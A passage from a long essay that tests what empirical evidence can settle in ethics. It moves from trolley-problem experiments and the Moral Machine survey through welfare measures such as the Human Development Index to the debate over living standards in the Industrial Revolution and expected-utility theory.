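In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) replied that this argument either rests on a shoddy inference or makes the brain scans irrelevant. The shoddy inference is that a judgement must be unreliable because it is emotional or because it evolved. Compassion for a drowning child is emotional too, and our concern for the greater number presumably also has an evolutionary history. A better argument would be that the refusals are a response to how close the killer is to the victim, which doesn't matter morally.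 But the claim that closeness doesn't matter is a moral premise, and the brain scans did not establish it.

Berker is right about the scans. Simpler experiments on behaviour can do more, because people often don't know what they are responding to. In 2009 Greene's team changed the footbridge story. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push the man by hand, 31 per cent approved. When a distant switch would drop him through a trapdoor, 63 per cent did. Hardly anyone would defend the principle that a killing is worse because the killer used his muscles, so a person who learns that this swayed her has some reason to doubt her reaction. Greene defended this way of arguing, which combines an experimental finding with a moral premise that few people dispute, in a 2014 paper, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*. But more than a third of people still did not approve of using the trapdoor. They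 may object to using a man to stop a trolley, and the experiment does not show that they are wrong.

### Counting moral opinions

Greene's percentages measure moral opinion, which surveys can measure like other kinds of opinion. An accurate poll in a slave-owning society might have found that a large majority favoured slavery, but that majority would still have been wrong.

The largest such study is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. They built a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes. The visitor chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed somebody. Each session had 13 such accidents, which varied in nine ways. The characters at risk could be people or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians,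 and crossing legally or illegally, and the car could spare them either by staying on course or by swerving. Because a computer varied these details at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of being spared.

"The Moral Machine experiment" collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young instead of old raised a character's chance of being spared by 49 percentage points.

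The researchers then compared 130 countries and found three broad groups. The Western group included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern group included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group included most of Latin America. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group. The Southern group favoured people over pets less strongly than the others, and favoured women and fit people more strongly. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with more economic inequality, people treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally.

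The participants found the website themselves, and many were young, educated men. Forty million answers give a very precise estimate of what such people chose, but they can't show what the people of Japan or Brazil think. Participants also had no way to say that the car should ignore age or status. In a 2020 study, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat people equally, and most participants chose it. Some of the original preferences may therefore have come from the design of the questions.

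Even a perfect count of moral opinions would have limited uses. A government could use it to predict whether the public would resent a rule, such as the one a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which forbids driverless cars to choose between victims by age or sex. The count could also show that a principle a philosopher calls obvious is not obvious to people in Jakarta. If people are entitled to a say in the rules they live under, a count of their opinions matters for that reason too, but no count can establish that entitlement, which is itself a moral claim. Volunteers in Peru favoured sparing women more strongly than volunteers in Japan did, but it does not follow that a woman crossing a street in Lima has a better claim to be spared than a woman in Tokyo.

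## The case for measures that state their values openly

Official statistics depend on words such as "poor", "healthy" and "well-being", which, like "cruel", judge as well as describe. Several philosophers and economists therefore propose a compromise. They accept that we can measure poverty or well-being, but point out that anyone who does so makes a moral judgement in deciding what to count. They want researchers to make that judgement in public, where the people it affects can dispute it.

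### Words that describe and judge at once

The British philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as cowardice "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). We have to look at what a soldier did to find out whether he was a coward, but calling him one also criticises him. "Good" and "right" are thin by comparison, because we can use them to judge an act while saying very little about what happened.

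Some philosophers, notably R. M. Hare, thought they could split a thick concept into a neutral description and a separate expression of approval or disapproval. "Cruel" would then mean something like "causes deep suffering", plus disapproval. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam replied in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that the neutral description doesn't match the acts we call cruel. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel, while someone who sets out to corrupt a gifted young person may be very cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. To apply the word correctly to new cases, a person has to understand why people condemn cruelty.

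The same seems true of "poor". A student and a pensioner may live on the same small income, and whether to count both as poor depends on what we think nobody should have to go without. A researcher can't remove that judgement and measure what is left. But people's use of a thick word doesn't make the judgement it expresses correct. Many people understand "unchaste" but refuse to use it because they reject the judgement it expresses.

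### Mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls a scientific generalisation a "mixed claim" if it is about something whose definition relies on a value. "Long commutes raise blood pressure" is an ordinary empirical claim, but "Long commutes lower well-being" is mixed because nobody can test it without first deciding what makes a life go well.

A researcher who picks a definition of well-being takes a side, because people dispute what well-being is. In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel pointed out that a vet can call an animal anaemic on the basis of a blood count without saying whether anaemia is bad, but that works because nobody disputes the standard for anaemia. The well-being researcher could make her finding conditional, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes lower it", but she would still have chosen which definition to study,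 and a minister who reads the finding will probably ignore the condition. Alexandrova argues similarly in *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, on The Brains Blog, that even scientists who only want reliable generalisations must decide which of people's many feelings and opinions about their lives matter.

She would rather keep mixed claims and set rules for handling them. Researchers should first identify the value judgements in their measures, including those in routine decisions such as the choice of a questionnaire. They should then check whether the finding holds across the competing views about values. If long commutes make people less satisfied, more miserable during the day and less able to see their friends, researchers can accept that commuting harms well-being without settling what well-being is. Where the finding depends on the definition, they should consult the people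 with a stake in it, including those whose well-being they are studying.

### What people are able to do

Before Alexandrova set out rules for choosing a measure, Amartya Sen had proposed what to measure in a 1979 lecture called *Equality of What?* He argued that income is only a means, and that people differ in what they can do with it. A man who cannot walk, for example, needs more money than his neighbour to get to work. Sen proposed measuring people's capabilities instead, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as eating enough or appearing in public without shame. A woman who is fasting eats as little as one who is starving, but she has a capability the other lacks because she could choose to eat.

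Sen also argued against relying on how people feel about their lives, because people adapt to deprivation. In a survey in 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, 48.5 per cent of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen thought it very unlikely that the widows were healthier, given how badly Indian families treated them. He concluded that they had learned to expect little and had stopped seeing their condition as something to complain about. Harris's example of starving people whose brains a scientist might alter to make them content is an extreme version of this effect.

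Martha Nussbaum met women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme told them they could expect better. Nussbaum responded with a list of ten central capabilities that every government should secure up to some minimum. The list includes bodily health, education, friendship, play and a say in politics. Sen refused to endorse a fixed list because he thought each society should choose its own through public debate.

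The argument from adaptation is convincing about food and water, but it becomes dangerous if people apply it too freely. A researcher who may set aside what a woman says about her own life can set aside anything he disagrees with. Some people with few possessions have adapted to poverty, and others want few possessions. Capabilities help to tell them apart, since the second group would live the same way with more money, but researchers usually have to offer them the money to find that out.

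### Ranking without agreed weights

People who agree on a list will still disagree about how much each item matters. Sen proposed ranking two options only when all reasonable weights give the same answer. Suppose one policy scores 0.8 for health and 0.5 for schooling, and another scores 0.5 for health and 0.7 for schooling. If health has a weight of *w* and schooling has the rest, the totals are 0.5 + 0.3*w* and 0.7 − 0.2*w*. The first policy wins whenever *w* is above 0.4. If every reasonable person would give health a weight between 0.5 and 0.8, they can adopt the first policy without agreeing on an exact weight. If some would go as low as 0.3, Sen leaves the two policies unranked, which is different from calling them equally good.

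A partial ranking of this kind is often sufficient. People can agree that a famine is worse than no famine without agreeing on weights. But a partial ranking is less useful to a finance minister who can fund only ten of a hundred proposals, because it may leave most pairs unranked.

### The Human Development Index, worked for India

The best-known measure to come out of this thinking, the Human Development Index (HDI), ranks every country anyway. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched it in 1990 at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Sen helped, although he doubted that a single number could do justice to human lives. Haq wanted a measure as crude as national income, so that politicians would notice it, but one that better reflected how people live.

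The index combines health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the method. Each figure becomes a score between 0 and 1 according to how far it lies between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling. IANS's *India's entry into high human development category* (2026) reports the latest figures for India, the country Snow had most in mind:

| | India, 2025 | Floor | Ceiling | Score |
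|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 72.5 years | 20 | 85 | 52.5 ÷ 65 = 0.808 |
| Schooling a child can expect | 13 years | 0 | 18 | 13 ÷ 18 = 0.722 |
| Average schooling of adults | 7.3 years | 0 | 15 | 7.3 ÷ 15 = 0.487 |
| National income per head | $10,332 | $100 | $75,000 | ln(103.32) ÷ ln(750) = 0.701 |

The two schooling scores average 0.604. The index is the cube root of the health, education and income scores multiplied together: (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^⅓ = 0.699. UNDP publishes 0.700, and rounding in the inputs explains the difference. The threshold for UNDP's "high human development" group is also 0.700, and India entered that group for the first time in December 2026. India's score was 0.436 in 1990, so the long-term rise is real, but its entry into the group depends on the third decimal place.

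Every step in this calculation involves a value judgement. UNDP gives the three parts equal weight. It multiplies them so that high income can't easily make up for bad schools; a simple average would give India 0.704. It takes the logarithm of income because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and it ignores income above $75,000.

It also ignores who has the money, which was Sissy Jupe's question. UNDP addresses this with a second index that deducts for inequality. If two people earn $2,000 and $8,000, their average is $5,000, but UNDP would use the square root of 2,000 × 8,000, which is $4,000, a deduction of one fifth. Statisticians can make the deduction larger or smaller by changing one number in the formula, and they can't determine from the data which number to choose. India's score falls to 0.490 on this index, according to *India Enters the High Human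 Development Group at 0.700* (Bhagatkar, 2026).

### The price of a year of life

UNDP publishes its formula and explains its floors and ceilings, but Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, showed in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that it had left an important value unstated. The index combines income with life expectancy, so it sets a rate of exchange between them. One can calculate how much extra income per head would raise a country's score as much as one more year of life expectancy.

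The calculation is short. If *L* is life expectancy, a small gain in it raises the health score by a proportion of 1/(*L* − 20) per year. If *Y* is income, an extra dollar raises the income score by a proportion of 1/(*Y* × ln(*Y*/100)). The index multiplies the scores, so equal proportional gains have equal effects, and a year of life is worth *Y* × ln(*Y*/100) ÷ (*L* − 20) dollars. Applied to UNDP's figures for Benin and India, and to two invented countries, this gives:

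| | Income per head | Life expectancy | Income worth one more year | As a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented very poor country | $800 | 60 | $42 | 5% |
| Benin, 2023 | $3,806 | 60.8 | $339 | 9% |
| India, 2025 | $10,332 | 72.5 | $913 | 9% |
| Invented rich country | $70,000 | 82 | $7,396 | 11% |

Ravallion found an even wider range in the 2010 version of the index, which had a higher income floor, from 51 cents for a year of life in Zimbabwe to almost $9,000 in the richest countries. A poor country whose hospitals were collapsing could therefore have improved its score with a little economic growth.

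UNDP's researchers replied that the index measures capabilities, not what people would pay to live longer, and that the figure is low in poor countries because extra income does so much good there. The last column of the table partly supports them, since the value of a year stays at around a tenth of income from Benin to the rich country, which doesn't seem outrageous. But their defence fails for the very poorest. Ravallion's figure for Zimbabwe was 0.3 per cent of income, and it was that low only because Zimbabwe's income was close to the floor UNDP had chosen. Nobody at UNDP had decided that a year of a Zimbabwean's life was worth 51 cents, and few readers could have noticed that the formula implied it. GiveWell's moral weights are at least as debatable, but a donor can read them and object.

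### Thirty-one indicators and no agreed headline

The United Nations is trying to agree on measures to set beside gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. In May 2025, at the request of member states, the Secretary-General appointed an independent High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. A year later, its final report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposed 31 indicators, though participants at a meeting in October 2025 had stressed the need for 15 to 20. The indicators cover present well-being, equity, sustainability, and principles such as peace and human rights, and about half come from the UN's existing development goals.

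The group had to recommend indicators that were both "country-owned" and "universally applicable", which is difficult if societies value different things. Governments now have to negotiate over the proposal. The UN (2026) reports that a paper setting out the elements of a possible agreement went to member states on 4 September, after more than 160 submissions. Governments and others still disagreed about whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index. On 10 November the UN announced that talks would resume under Spain and Malaysia, leading towards negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

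This repeats Haq's disagreement with Sen. With 31 separate indicators, readers can apply whatever weights they like, but hardly any country will beat another on all of them. If the indicators were independent, like coin tosses, the chance that one of two countries would lead on all 31 would be about one in a billion. Real indicators tend to move together, so the real chance is much higher, but a long list will still leave most similar countries unranked, so journalists will keep ranking them by GDP.

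The September paper would also leave political direction to governments and technical work to statistical offices. If Alexandrova is right, the two won't separate that neatly. Ravallion's 51 cents, for example, came from a technical choice about a floor.

A longer list catches things that a short index misses. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduced a separate index of people's relationship with nature. Its scores are almost the same for the countries with the lowest human development (0.62) and those with the highest (0.61).

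### Who sets the weights

A sceptic can object that stating the weights openly doesn't settle the disagreement over values. People who once argued about whether a society was doing well now argue about whether health should count for a third or a half of the score. Whoever wins that argument gets the ranking they wanted, and it looks more precise than it is. Leavis would add that the committee designing the measure has already excluded whatever it couldn't find an indicator for.

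Sensitivity tests are a partial answer, because they show which results depend on the weights. In its 2025 report, UNDP gave India and Bangladesh the same score for 2023, 0.685. Bangladeshis lived 2.7 years longer, while Indians had slightly more schooling and income. If health counts for half and schooling and income for a quarter each, Bangladesh leads by 0.721 to 0.712. If health counts for a fifth and the others for two-fifths each, India leads by 0.664 to 0.657. Any claim that one of these countries is more developed therefore depends on a choice of weights. But India scores higher than Benin whatever the weights, because it was ahead on life expectancy, both schooling figures and income. A sceptic could dispute that result only by choosing a different list of measures.

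Errors in the data can matter about as much as the choice of weights. Bhagatkar notes that UNDP has since revised India's score for 2023 from 0.685 to 0.692, a change nearly as large as the lead that changing the weights gave either country.

But a sensitivity test can only vary the weights on what is already included. To decide what to include, researchers can ask the people whose lives they are measuring. The British health economist Joanna Coast and her colleagues did this for ICECAP-O, a measure meant for judging health and social care for older people. They first interviewed 40 people over 65 in England at length. Health mattered to these people largely because losing it stopped them from doing other things they valued. The researchers drew five capabilities from the interviews: attachment (love and friendship), security, role (doing things that make one feel valued), enjoyment and control.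 They then consulted another 19 people to refine the wording. Finally, they set the weights by showing older people descriptions of lives and asking which feature of each life was best and which was worst. Attachment, which a committee of doctors would probably have left out, received the largest weight.

Alexandrova and Fabian went further by working with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship, to decide what "thriving" should mean for the people it helps. They argue that when a measure will guide public policy, researchers should not settle such a question alone, however good their reasons, because they have no special authority over other people's values.

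*We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values*, a 2025 paper in the philosophy of science, rejects this compromise. It objects that the compromise's defenders treat political legitimacy as something added to ordinary measurement and rely on a premise they have not supported. There are also practical reasons for doubt. Researchers decide whom to invite, and the people who come may disagree with one another or with those who stayed at home. Adaptation is a problem here too, since people who have stopped hoping for something may not ask for it to go on the list. Including people in different circumstances helps, because someone who escaped hardship may name what the others no longer mention.

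Joint design works best when a measure has a clear purpose and a clear group of people it concerns, as with ICECAP-O and Turn2us. It is much harder for an index of 193 countries. The more closely a measure fits one group, the less useful it is for comparing that group with another. In the UN's talks, people will take part mainly through their governments, and a government that scores badly on an indicator has a reason to keep it off the list.

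## Did industrialisation make the poor better off?

Snow thought poor people's own choices had answered this question. He told his Cambridge audience that wherever the poor had the chance, they had "walked off the land into the factories". Leavis called this brute assertion and said the real history was far more complex. In a letter published in The Spectator on 30 March 1962, a historian replied that Snow's claim was "a simple historical fact", and that Leavis would have known this if he had read the previous thirty years' research on the Industrial Revolution.

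People moved to the towns, and the 1851 census was the first to record about half the population living there. But this doesn't show that factory life was better than their old life, because they may no longer have had that life to go back to. Between 1750 and 1850 Parliament passed roughly 4,000 Acts that turned shared land into private farms, while the population of England nearly trebled. A labourer who had lost the common where he grazed his cow might prefer the mill to what was left of village life and still be worse off than his father had been.

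Snow's recent examples fit his claim badly. He admired the speed at which Russia and China had industrialised, though he admitted it had caused great suffering, much of it unnecessary. He also remarked that nothing had interrupted the Chinese. When he said this, in May 1959, a famine had already begun in China, largely because the government was taking grain and labour from the villages in a rush to industrialise. Tens of millions of people, who had not been free to choose between the land and the factories, had died by the end of 1961.

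### Wages, heights and deaths in Britain

Economic historians usually start with the real wage, which is how much a worker's pay will buy. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that British real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In 1998 Charles Feinstein recalculated pay and prices, and allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He found that the standard of living of the average working-class family rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

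Much of the remaining disagreement is about prices. Gregory Clark's 2005 real-wage series rises faster than Feinstein's, although they used similar figures for money wages. Robert Allen compared their price indices item by item, combined the parts he thought were better, and got a result close to Feinstein's.

Allen then compared wages with output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by about 46 per cent and real wages by about 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by about 90 per cent and real wages by about 123 per cent. He called the first period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. On these figures, industry eventually made workers much richer, but a girl who started in a mill at ten in 1790 would have been sixty before wages had risen much.

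Height is a useful check on wage figures as a measure of living standards, because children who are underfed or often ill grow less. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used the records of military recruits to estimate the heights of British men. In figures that the economic historian Robert Fogel drew largely from their work, men who reached adulthood between 1750 and 1775 averaged 165.9 centimetres. The average was 171.6 for those who reached adulthood between 1825 and 1850, and 169.3 for the next generation. Average height rose while wages were almost flat, then fell just as wages began to rise.

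Other researchers, including John Komlos, think that heights were already falling in the late eighteenth century. The records are also hard to interpret, because a volunteer army gets the men who have no better offer. If civilian wages rise, tall and healthy men may stay away, and the average recruit may become shorter even though the population has not. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argued in 2017 that this could account for much of the apparent decline. Heights therefore can't settle the dispute about wages.

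Death rates are the strongest evidence against Snow's account of the early factory towns. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s. It did not clearly pass its 1820s level until the 1870s. Life expectancy in England as a whole rose from about 36 in the 1780s to about 40 in the 1820s, then stayed there for decades.

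In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death among labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. But average age at death also depends on how many children a place has, so a growing town full of young families will have a low average even if it is no more dangerous than anywhere else. William Farr's life tables correct for this, and they still show that in 1841 a newborn could expect to live about 26 years in Liverpool and 45 in Surrey.

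National averages can also mislead when the population shifts from healthier places to less healthy ones. Suppose life expectancy is 45 in the countryside and 30 in the towns, and the share of children born in towns rises from a fifth to a half. The national figure falls from 42 to 37.5, although neither place has become less healthy. If life expectancy rises in both town and country while people keep moving to the towns, the average may not change.

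By 1900 wages, life expectancy and literacy had all risen a great deal. In 1840 about a third of bridegrooms and half of brides in England and Wales could not sign the marriage register, and by 1900 about 3 per cent could not. Snow credited "nothing but the industrial revolution" with bringing health, food and education to the very poor, but his account leaves out the decisions about how to spend the new wealth. Szreter has argued that towns became healthier when their councils paid for clean water and sewers, which they could have done earlier.

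Snow's defenders can reply that the population doubled between 1780 and 1840, so workers in 1840 should be compared with how that many people would have lived without industry, rather than with workers in 1780. The economic historian T. S. Ashton made this argument in 1948, pointing to Ireland, where the population had also grown fast and the potato famine of the 1840s killed about a million people. The comparison is suggestive, but Ireland also differed from England in who owned the land and who governed it, and no one can observe how England's growing population would have lived without factories.

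### Thompson and the experience of loss

The historian E. P. Thompson argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that both sides in the wage dispute could be right about the numbers and still overlook how workers had experienced the period. He accepted that average material standards probably rose slightly between 1790 and 1840. But he thought statistical averages and human experiences could "run in opposite directions", and that workers had lived through this slight improvement as "a catastrophic experience".

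Thompson argues in part that the average leaves some people out. Handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home, were well paid around 1800, but their weekly earnings fell by about two-thirds or more over the next thirty years as their numbers grew and power looms spread. A statistician can deal with that by publishing separate figures for weavers. Thompson's other point, about how people worked, is harder to measure. Weavers had chosen when to start and stop, and had worked beside their children. In the mill they worked to a bell under an overseer. If a weaver's son earned a little more there than his father had at home, a wage series would show the higher pay but not the change in how he worked.

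Some of what Thompson described can be counted. Hans-Joachim Voth used witnesses' statements at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, to work out what people were doing at different times of day. He found that annual working hours rose by a fifth or more between 1760 and 1800, largely because people stopped taking Mondays and many religious holidays off. Jane Humphries studied more than 600 working men's autobiographies and found that child labour increased during the early industrial period. Both findings support Thompson, since higher weekly earnings are worth less to a family that has to work longer and send its children to work younger.

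The autobiographies also contain evidence against him. Emma Griffin read about 350 of them for *Liberty's Dawn* (2013) and found that many men remembered industrial work as a release, because it was steadier and better paid and let them marry younger and answer to fewer people. She found much less of this among women and children. Snow's grandfather would have agreed with the men. But the autobiographers had survived, could write, and had often done well, so their accounts are probably too cheerful.

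Workers' choices are also evidence. Many handloom weavers stayed at their looms for years after a mill would have paid more, which suggests that they valued their independence highly. But some may have stayed because they couldn't get mill work, since mill owners often preferred to hire women and children. If most weavers had gladly left as soon as a mill would take them, Thompson's account of their loss would be much less believable. His view can therefore be tested against evidence, provided that his supporters don't attribute every mill worker's contentment to having got used to the mill.

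### Offering factory jobs at random

Historians can't know how the people who entered the mills would have lived if they had stayed away. Blattman and Dercon (2018), in *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health*, avoided this problem in modern Ethiopia by offering industrial jobs at random. They approached about 300 firms and found five that were about to hire a large batch of workers and were willing to choose among suitable applicants by lottery. Three made drinks, shoes, or textiles and clothing, and two were commercial farms growing flowers and vegetables.

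About 950 people entered the lottery. Four-fifths were women, and their average age was 22. The researchers assigned 304 of them to a job offer, 285 to a grant of about $300 with five days of business training, and 358 to a comparison group that received neither. The jobs paid $1 to $1.50 a day and took 45 to 50 hours a week.

A third of the people offered a job left the firm within a month, and 77 per cent left within a year. Most of them left industrial work altogether. After a year, the job offer had made no difference to income or total hours worked, but it had damaged people's health. About 7 per cent of those offered a job had serious difficulty with everyday physical activities, compared with 4 per cent of the comparison group. Workers had complained of dust, chemical fumes and fainting. People who received the grant were earning about a third more than the comparison group.

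Five years later, nearly all these differences had gone. Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2020), in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, found that neither the job nor the grant had a lasting effect on income. The harm to health had also disappeared, and a breathing test, which did not rely on self-reports, showed no difference between the groups. The job offer had added only about three months of factory work over the five years, so the study can't rule out lasting harm to people who spend decades in a factory.

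The experiment weakens Snow's argument from what the poor choose, because how long people stay in a factory job is better evidence of what they think of it than how many apply. There were about three applicants for every job, as Snow would have predicted, which shows that people needed work. But most had only a hazy idea of what the work involved, and they quit soon after trying it. In interviews, young people described factory work as something to fall back on until they found something better.

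The experiment does not show that Ethiopia would be better off without factories. Snow's claim was about whole countries over several generations, while the experiment compared people living in the same growing economy. If new factories raise pay for everyone nearby, by competing for workers or bringing customers to market stalls, the comparison group gains too and the experiment can't detect the effect. Few of the applicants were peasants leaving the land. Results also differ between firms. Blattman and colleagues cite another Ethiopian experiment in which factory jobs raised both employment and earnings, at least in the short run.

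### Snow's forecast for the year 2000

Snow predicted that the gap between rich and poor countries would not last to 2000, because the poor had noticed it and would not put up with it. He was wrong about income. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's output per head was about eleven times India's in 1950 and still about ten times in 2001. The absolute difference almost trebled over that period. India has grown much faster since then, and the ratio is now between five and six.

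Snow was closer to the truth about length of life. *The gap in life expectancy between India and the UK has halved* (Rukmini S, 2026) gives United Nations estimates of 41 years for India and 69 for Britain in 1950. The gap was still about fifteen years in 2000, but by 2024 life expectancy in India was 72, less than ten years behind Britain. The 1950 estimates suggest that Snow exaggerated when he said that Indians lived less than half as long as the English. He may have relied on an older figure of about 32 years, from the Indian census. Life expectancy is lower in Africa, at 64.4 compared with 79.6 in Europe, according to *All countries*, a table from INED, the French institute for population studies. An African child today can therefore expect a shorter life than a British child could in 1950.

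Life expectancy in India rose long before its income began to catch up, so health can improve before a country industrialises. Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Kerala achieved long lives and high literacy with little industry by spending on clinics and schools. But they used vaccines and drugs that industrial countries had developed, so they are only partial exceptions to Snow's rule.

Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, estimates that the share of the world's people who are extremely poor fell from about 60 per cent in 1950 to about 10 per cent now, though the early figures are very uncertain because few countries ran surveys. The number of poor people rose with population growth from roughly 1.5 billion in 1950 to 2.3 billion in 1990, then fell to 811 million in 2026. The World Bank's *Poverty* page attributes most of the fall since 1990 to economic growth in East and South Asia, which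 is what Snow had hoped for. He was sure the capital would have to come from abroad, but China and India paid for most of their investment out of their own savings.

These counts depend on where the World Bank draws the line. In June 2025 it raised the line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains how it arrived at this. Its staff took the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries, converted them into dollars with an allowance for local prices, and chose the middle one. This was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04, which they rounded down. Prices account for only a small part of the increase. Most of it came from new national lines, which poor countries had raised after better surveys showed that households consumed more than earlier ones had recorded. The change affected regions very differently, as figures from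 the World Bank (2025) show:

| People in extreme poverty in 2022 | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 448.0 million | 558.8 million |
| South Asia | 186.2 million | 141.5 million |
| East Asia and Pacific | 20.3 million | 54.0 million |
| World | 712.8 million | 838.0 million |

South Asia's count fell despite the higher line because the Bank adopted new survey data for India at the same time. Indian interviewers used to ask what people had consumed in the past 30 days. They now ask about the past week for perishable food and the past year for some infrequent purchases, and people report consuming more. The revisions raised the global count of extremely poor people by 125 million, although nobody's living conditions had changed.

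The World Bank's revision of its extreme poverty line raised the estimated poverty rate for 1990 by 6 percentage points and the rate for 2022 by only 1.5, so the estimated number of people who had escaped extreme poverty rose from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion. The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) objects that the Bank's own expert commission had advised it not to change the line until 2030.

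Progress against poverty looks much smaller when measured with a much higher line. About 3.7 billion people lived on less than $8.30 a day in 1990, and the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) gives the same number for 2026, although population growth means that their share of the world's population fell from about 70 per cent to 45 per cent. The rate of extreme poverty, measured with the lower line, is the same as in 2019, and Mahler calculates that it would rise to about 15 per cent by 2050 if countries continued on their present paths.

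### What the figures settle between Snow and Leavis

Snow was right that industrial growth can lift very many people out of hunger and early death, and the evidence from Asia is now far better than anything he had in 1959. Leavis was also right that the history was more complex than people simply moving from the land to the factories. More research on wages or deaths could still change the details of either conclusion.

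The British figures also support Leavis's complaint about "jam tomorrow" in a way he did not argue himself. Most of the people who lived through the worst decades in Liverpool and Manchester had died before wages and life expectancy clearly improved, so the gains went to their grandchildren. Historians can estimate what each generation lost or gained. But whether the later gains made up for the earlier losses depends on whether a benefit to one person can compensate for harm to another, which cannot be settled with wage data.

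The figures also do not show whether people live well once they have enough to eat, but they do bear on Leavis's question about the Indian peasant. The artist Michael Ayrton (1962) answered it in a letter to the same magazine, writing that people who spend their lives struggling to stay alive often lack the strength to develop their human capacities at all. If he was right, figures on hunger are evidence about how fully people can live, at least among the very poor. They are much weaker evidence about a mill worker in 1900, who was better fed than his grandfather but had less say over his working day. Only people who had known both lives could have said which was better, and almost all of them died before surveys began.

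## Can different kinds of good be placed on one scale?

Even a weaver who had worked at both the loom and the mill might not have known which life was better. The mill paid more, but at the loom he could stop work when he liked. If extra pay and lost freedom have no fixed rate of exchange, better wage data won't show whether he gained. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable, meaning we cannot place them on one scale of value.

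### What numbers require

Numbers can represent how good things are only if any two of the things can be ranked, as better, worse or equally good. The rankings must also be consistent, so that if the mill is better than the loom and the loom is better than the farm, the mill is better than the farm. For a short list of options, these two conditions are enough. Each option can be given a number equal to how many options on the list it is at least as good as, and better options will always get higher numbers.

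When goods come in continuous amounts, it also matters whether people can trade one for another. Suppose that the slightest gain in freedom outweighs any amount of money, and that money matters only when freedom is equal. A life with a given amount of freedom and £2 must then get a higher number than one with the same freedom and £1. No life with more or less freedom can have a number between those two, so each level of freedom needs its own stretch of the number line. These stretches can't overlap, and each contains at least one fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as levels of freedom. But a continuous range has more levels than there are fractions, so no single numerical scale can represent this ranking.

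### Utilities from lotteries

A ranking gives only an ordinal scale. If you choose tea over coffee, we learn that you prefer tea, but not by how much. Early in the twentieth century, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and others therefore doubted that numerical utilities made sense. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, their challenge was that it is unclear what it means to say that an outcome has utility 5.

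The British philosopher Frank Ramsey found an answer in 1926: people's choices between gambles reveal more than the order of their preferences. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern rediscovered the idea in the 1940s and proved a theorem about it. They considered lotteries with known chances. Write *p*A + (1 − *p*)B for a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and B otherwise, A ≽ B for "she likes A at least as much as B", and A ~ B for "she is indifferent between them". The theorem assumes four axioms, which LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* also sets out:

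| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | She can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Her preferences never go round in a circle |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ~ B for some *p* | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as attractive as the one in the middle |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for any C and any *p* above 0 | Mixing the same chance of something else into both sides changes nothing |

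If her preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give every outcome a utility *u* such that she always prefers the lottery whose average utility, weighted by the chances, is higher. The only other numbers that work are *au* + *b*, with *a* positive. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives computer-checked proofs that the utilities exist and are unique except for this rescaling.

Suppose a music student, Nora, would most like to play in an orchestra and would least like to work in a shop. We can choose two points on the scale freely, so we call the orchestra 100 and the shop 0. We offer her either a teaching post for certain or a lottery between the orchestra and the shop. She takes the lottery if the chance of the orchestra is 90 per cent, but prefers the teaching post if it is 50 per cent. At 70 per cent she doesn't mind which she gets, so teaching has a utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3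 × 0 = 70. She is indifferent between an office job and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the orchestra, so the office job has a utility of 40.

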